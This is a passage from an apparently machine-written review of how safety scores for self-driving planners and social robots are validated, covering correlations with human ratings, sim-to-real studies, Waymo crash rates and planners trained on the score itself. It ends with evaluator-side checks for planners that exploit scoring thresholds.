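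Open-loop tests may work better for comparing versions of one planner than for comparing different planners. Wang and colleagues cite a Waymo study in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures fell together in a regular way as researchers gave one family of networks more data and computing power. The relationship did not hold across different families. A developer choosing between two training runs therefore has more reason to trust an open-loop test than a reader has when comparing planners from two laboratories.

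### Comparing scores with people's ratings

Simulated drives cannot settle whether a score captures good behaviour, because someone also had to choose the simulator's scoring rules, so some researchers compare scores with human ratings. An early example is *Quantitative Evaluation of Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Gao, Paulissen and colleagues, 2020), from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The paper introduces QED, a score from 0 to 100 that covers lane position, weaving, speed and collisions, and compares it with human ratings of 30 simulated drivers in six CARLA towns. The linear correlation averaged 0.96 where good and bad drivers were easy to tell apart, and 0.82 where the raters had to compare different kinds of bad driving.

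In the harder comparisons, the human raters agreed with each other slightly less than they agreed with QED. Disagreement between raters puts a practical limit on how closely any formula can match human judgement, since it can't match both people when they disagree about whether weaving is worse than speeding.

Robots among pedestrians are harder to judge, and simple measures do worse. In *Metrics vs Surveys*, Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025) recorded 24 runs of a real wheeled robot, three in each of eight situations. They turned the runs into top-down animations and asked 70 people to rate the robot for unobtrusiveness, friendliness, smoothness and how well it anticipated other people's movements. They also calculated 11 common measures for the same runs, including time to goal, speed, average minimum distance and the time spent in each zone of personal space.

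They then sorted the runs into two groups twice, once by the ratings and once by the measures, and checked whether the groups matched. On the scale they used, 1 means identical groups and 0 means a match no better than chance. With all 11 measures, the result was −0.04. They also tried all 2,047 possible combinations, and the best reached 0.54. It combined speed, average minimum distance, time in the intimate and personal zones, and an estimate of how strongly the robot and the people pushed each other off course.

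The best combination may look good partly by luck, because the researchers made 2,047 attempts with only 24 runs and did not test it on new runs. The −0.04 may be too low, because they scaled the two sets of data differently. The measures show only how a run compares with the other two runs in the same situation, while the ratings also reflect whether people liked one situation more than another. This alone could make the two groupings differ.

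The results for individual measures are more useful. Average minimum distance and time in the intimate zone were related to three of the four ratings, but barely to the fourth, smoothness. However, the animations showed only shapes moving on a plan, which can't convey how it feels when a robot comes up behind you. The 11 measures also don't include collisions, so the study doesn't show how people weigh them.

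### Ratings from people in the room

The *RESONATE* tests avoided the problem with animations because the 30 volunteers who rated the robot had also walked around it. Trepella and colleagues report that average minimum distance and perceived safety were strongly correlated across the eight navigation programs, and show this for two of the situations. In one, where a person walks towards the robot in a corridor, the program that kept 2.30 metres away got the highest safety rating (4.0 out of 5).

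Their published averages allow the same calculation for all seven situations in which volunteers rated safety.

| Situation | Correlation of distance with perceived safety |
|---|---|
| Two people cross from the same side | 0.88 |
| A person approaches in a corridor | 0.67 |
| The robot overtakes a person | 0.58 |
| Three people cross | 0.57 |
| Narrow turn | 0.49 |
| Mixed movements | 0.07 |
| Two people cross from opposite sides | −0.55 |

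The paper shows the two situations where the relationship between distance and perceived safety is strongest. When people crossed from opposite sides, the program that kept the largest distance, 0.94 metres, got the lowest safety rating, 1.9. Each figure is based on eight programs with five runs each, so much of the variation could be chance. Still, the results give little support for using distance as a stand-in for perceived safety in every situation.

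Perceived safety was also only part of what people liked. When two people crossed from the same side, the program with the highest safety rating (4.1) got only 1.3 for how natural its movement looked, because it kept hesitating. A robot benchmark that averages people's opinions into one score would mix these two judgements. People can also feel safe next to a robot that is about to hit them, so a benchmark measuring harm avoidance should report the safety rating separately, alongside actual contacts.

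### A measure learned from ratings

Researchers can train a network to predict people's ratings instead of choosing among existing measures. In *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of real and simulated robot movements from 0 to 1. Each rater also read a short description of the robot's task, such as carrying fragile objects or looking for a fire extinguisher.

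Of 49 participants, 34 answered all the control questions, and the researchers kept the 22 who were reasonably consistent with themselves and with the group, leaving 4,402 ratings. The network takes as input the robot's path, its distances from people and objects, any collisions, and numbers describing the task. Its predictions are much closer to the ratings than any single measure is.

| Measure | Linear correlation with ratings | Rank correlation |
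|---|---|---|
| Learned measure | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Reached the goal | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Collisions with people | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| Most people within 0.4 m at one time | −0.42 | −0.42 |
| Minimum distance to people | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Path efficiency | 0.11 | 0.05 |

The comparison favours the network because it combines all the other measures and was trained on ratings. A simple formula fitted to the same ratings would be a fairer baseline. Dropping the raters who disagreed with the group also made the ratings easier to predict.

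The correlation of −0.39 is consistent with people caring a lot about collisions. A run can get a bad rating for many reasons, and most runs probably contain no collision, so collisions alone can't account for much of the variation in ratings. Removing the collision inputs from the network reduced its agreement with the ratings more than removing any other group of inputs.

But a measure can predict people's ratings well without measuring safety. In the fire-extinguisher task, the learned measure gives scores near zero to a robot moving at 0.2 m/s and penalises close passes less. People may want that, but a robot can then make up for points lost to risky behaviour by hurrying. A language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also estimated the numbers describing the task from its description, including how far bumping into a human would be justified. Safety rules for a hospital robot should not depend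 on that estimate.

The network is also imprecise for single runs. Its average error is 0.16, so people might well prefer a run with a predicted rating of 0.6 to one with a predicted rating of 0.7.

Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (2025) uses human judgement to score driving plans. It contains 4,021 recorded segments, about 12 hours in total, chosen because they show rare situations. Raters scored several possible paths for each scene, and the rater feedback score measures how closely an agent's plan matches the paths they preferred. This is better than measuring the distance to the path one human driver took, because a scene can have more than one good path.

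According to *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026), the final score is the average of eleven category scores, so a category with few scenes counts as much as one with many. Two recent methods scored 7.84 and 7.856 on the hidden test set. The test is open-loop, and a difference of 0.016 points does not show which planner is safer. A plan close to a highly rated path could clip a cyclist whom that path just misses, so the benchmark needs a separate collision check.

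### From simulated rooms to real ones

One direct test of a simulator is to run the same agents in simulation and in reality. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) tested a set of indoor navigation networks on a real robot in a laboratory and in a simulated copy of the same space, then plotted each network's simulated performance against its real performance. Even a crude-looking simulator is a good guide if the networks that do better in simulation also do better in reality.

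With the settings of the 2019 Habitat navigation challenge, the correlation between success in simulation and success in reality was 0.18, so simulated scores barely predicted which networks would work on a real robot. The main cause was that the simulator let robots slide along walls, and the networks had learned to use this to get through places where a real robot would stop. With different settings, including no sliding, the correlation rose to 0.84. The researchers chose those settings to match the real results, so a fresh set of networks might give a lower figure.

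Later work supports this. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) compared simulated and real results for tasks such as pushing a cube, opening a drawer and navigating to a place shown in a photograph. Simulations that copied the real conditions, down to the number of training demonstrations, predicted the real results better than a general set of simulated tasks did.

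Both studies looked at success, however, and a robot can reach its goal in both simulation and the real world but bump into more furniture in one of them. To validate a safety score, researchers would have to compare the number of contacts and near misses in each. The *RESONATE* recordings would suit this well because they contain the exact positions of the robot and the people. Researchers could run the same eight programs in a simulator and check whether the same ones come closest to people. The results would probably differ if the simulated pedestrians never stepped aside.

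### Crashes on public roads

For cars, the strongest evidence comes from fleets that already operate without a human driver. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo researchers, compares crashes per million miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Regardless of fault, it counts crashes with any reported injury, an airbag deployment, and a suspected serious injury or worse. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 92% lower than the human estimate for crashes involving pedestrians and 96% lower for crashes between vehicles at intersections.

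Such a study measures harm per mile on real streets, which no benchmark can. But the company studied its own cars, and the result depends on estimates of how many human crashes go unreported and how risky the streets are where the cars drive. US roads see a little over one death per 100 million miles, so 56.7 million miles are too few to compare death rates.

Crash rates also leave out most of what benchmarks record, such as a car passing a stopped school bus without hitting anyone or turning left half a second ahead of an oncoming car. The other measurements are therefore still necessary when the crash rate is low.

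No published study appears to link a public benchmark's infraction score to crash rates on the road. Cao and colleagues state that they neither show nor claim a correlation between their score and real-world performance. Such a link is hard to test partly because the networks that researchers run on CARLA and NAVSIM aren't used to drive passengers, and the companies that run driverless taxis don't publish CARLA scores for their software.

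Another obstacle is the amount of driving required. If a typical agent has one injury crash per million kilometres, researchers would need roughly 43 crashes, and so 43 million kilometres, to estimate its rate to within about 30%. A correlation across ten agents would take 430 million kilometres, and each agent's software would have to stay the same throughout. The agents would also have to drive on similar streets. Otherwise a good agent in a busy city could look worse than a poor one in a quiet suburb.

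A company with a large fleet could run a smaller study by grouping its simulated tests by kind of encounter, such as left turns across traffic, and checking whether the kinds with the most simulated failures also have the most hard braking and near misses on the road. This comparison needs only one agent, and near misses are common enough to count. It would show whether the test identifies the agent's weaknesses on real roads, but not how many injuries a given score implies.

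### When planners train on the score that judges them

All these checks assume that the relationship between the score and good driving stays the same, but it may change if developers train on the score. Yang and colleagues write that researchers often use NAVSIM's total score directly as the reward in reinforcement learning for driving. *FactorDrive* (2026) adds the NAVSIM score to a reward for staying close to the human's path. Yang and colleagues note that fixed rules often miss how road users interact, such as whether a driver gives way at the right moment. A network trained on those rules is not rewarded for handling such interactions well.

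Training a planner on a score with pass-or-fail checks can raise the score while making the planner more dangerous. For example, a planner that imitates people might usually keep a time to collision of two seconds, about twice what NAVSIM's check requires. Training on the score could cut this to just over one second if doing so gained a little progress. Evaluators can look for this by plotting the time to collision in each encounter before and after training. A new cluster just above the threshold would be a strong sign.

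The leaderboard for NAVSIM's two-stage test shows a pattern that may come from this kind of optimisation. The table gives Cao and colleagues' figures for eight planners. The last three columns are first-stage averages, and consistency is how well successive plans agree.

| Planner | Total | Drivable area | Progress | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser, camera only | 25.1 | 79.5 | 84.1 | 79.1 |
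| NavFormer | 34.1 | 92.4 | 83.8 | 60.9 |
| RAP | 39.6 | 94.4 | 83.8 | 66.2 |
| ZTRS | 48.1 | 97.5 | 66.6 | 44.0 |
| GuideFlow | 51.5 | 98.0 | 79.6 | 58.2 |
| SimScale | 53.2 | 99.1 | 69.6 | 28.4 |
| DrivoR | 54.5 | 98.2 | 75.4 | 70.2 |
| PDM-Closed | 56.6 | 98.8 | 100 | 36.0 |

PDM-Closed, which picks its paths with a version of the same formula and sets the standard for progress, has the highest total but often changes its plan from one moment to the next. SimScale is even less consistent in the first stage. Giving up consistency to stay in the drivable area makes sense under this formula. Consistency has a weight of only 2 out of 16 in the weighted average, so scoring 51 points below the camera-only TransFuser on consistency lowers SimScale's average by about 6 points out of 100. Leaving the drivable area reduces a scene's score to zero, and TransFuser does this in about a fifth of the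 scenes.

The four best learned planners in the table also make less progress than the three weakest. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, progress correlated with better closed-loop driving, so it is unclear how the top four would do on Bench2Drive. Some of their caution may be appropriate for such difficult scenes.

These results don't prove that training on the score makes driving worse. DrivoR predicts the score's components for each candidate path. Its total score is more than twice that of the camera-only TransFuser, and it keeps this lead in a test with difficult scenes and unfamiliar starting positions. It also stays on the road far more often, which is a real improvement. But the planners differ in many other ways, so the table can't isolate the effect of training on the score.

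A cleaner test compares two versions of the same network, one trained only to imitate human drivers and one also trained on the reward. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) tests such pairs for several planners on the standard scenes, the two-stage test and a collection of difficult cases. If the reward-trained version improves only on the standard scenes, it has probably learned to score well on them without driving better in general.

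Besides different scenes, evaluators need at least one measure not used in training, such as post-encroachment time, the smallest clearance in each pass, or collisions in a closed-loop simulator. If the same formula scores every set of scenes, a planner that cuts its safety margin to just above the threshold will pass the check in all of them.

Human ratings could serve this purpose as long as nobody trains on them. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues suggest that developers could also use their learned measure as a training reward. People would then need to rate the trained robot afresh, because it might have learned behaviour that scores well on the measure but that people would not like.
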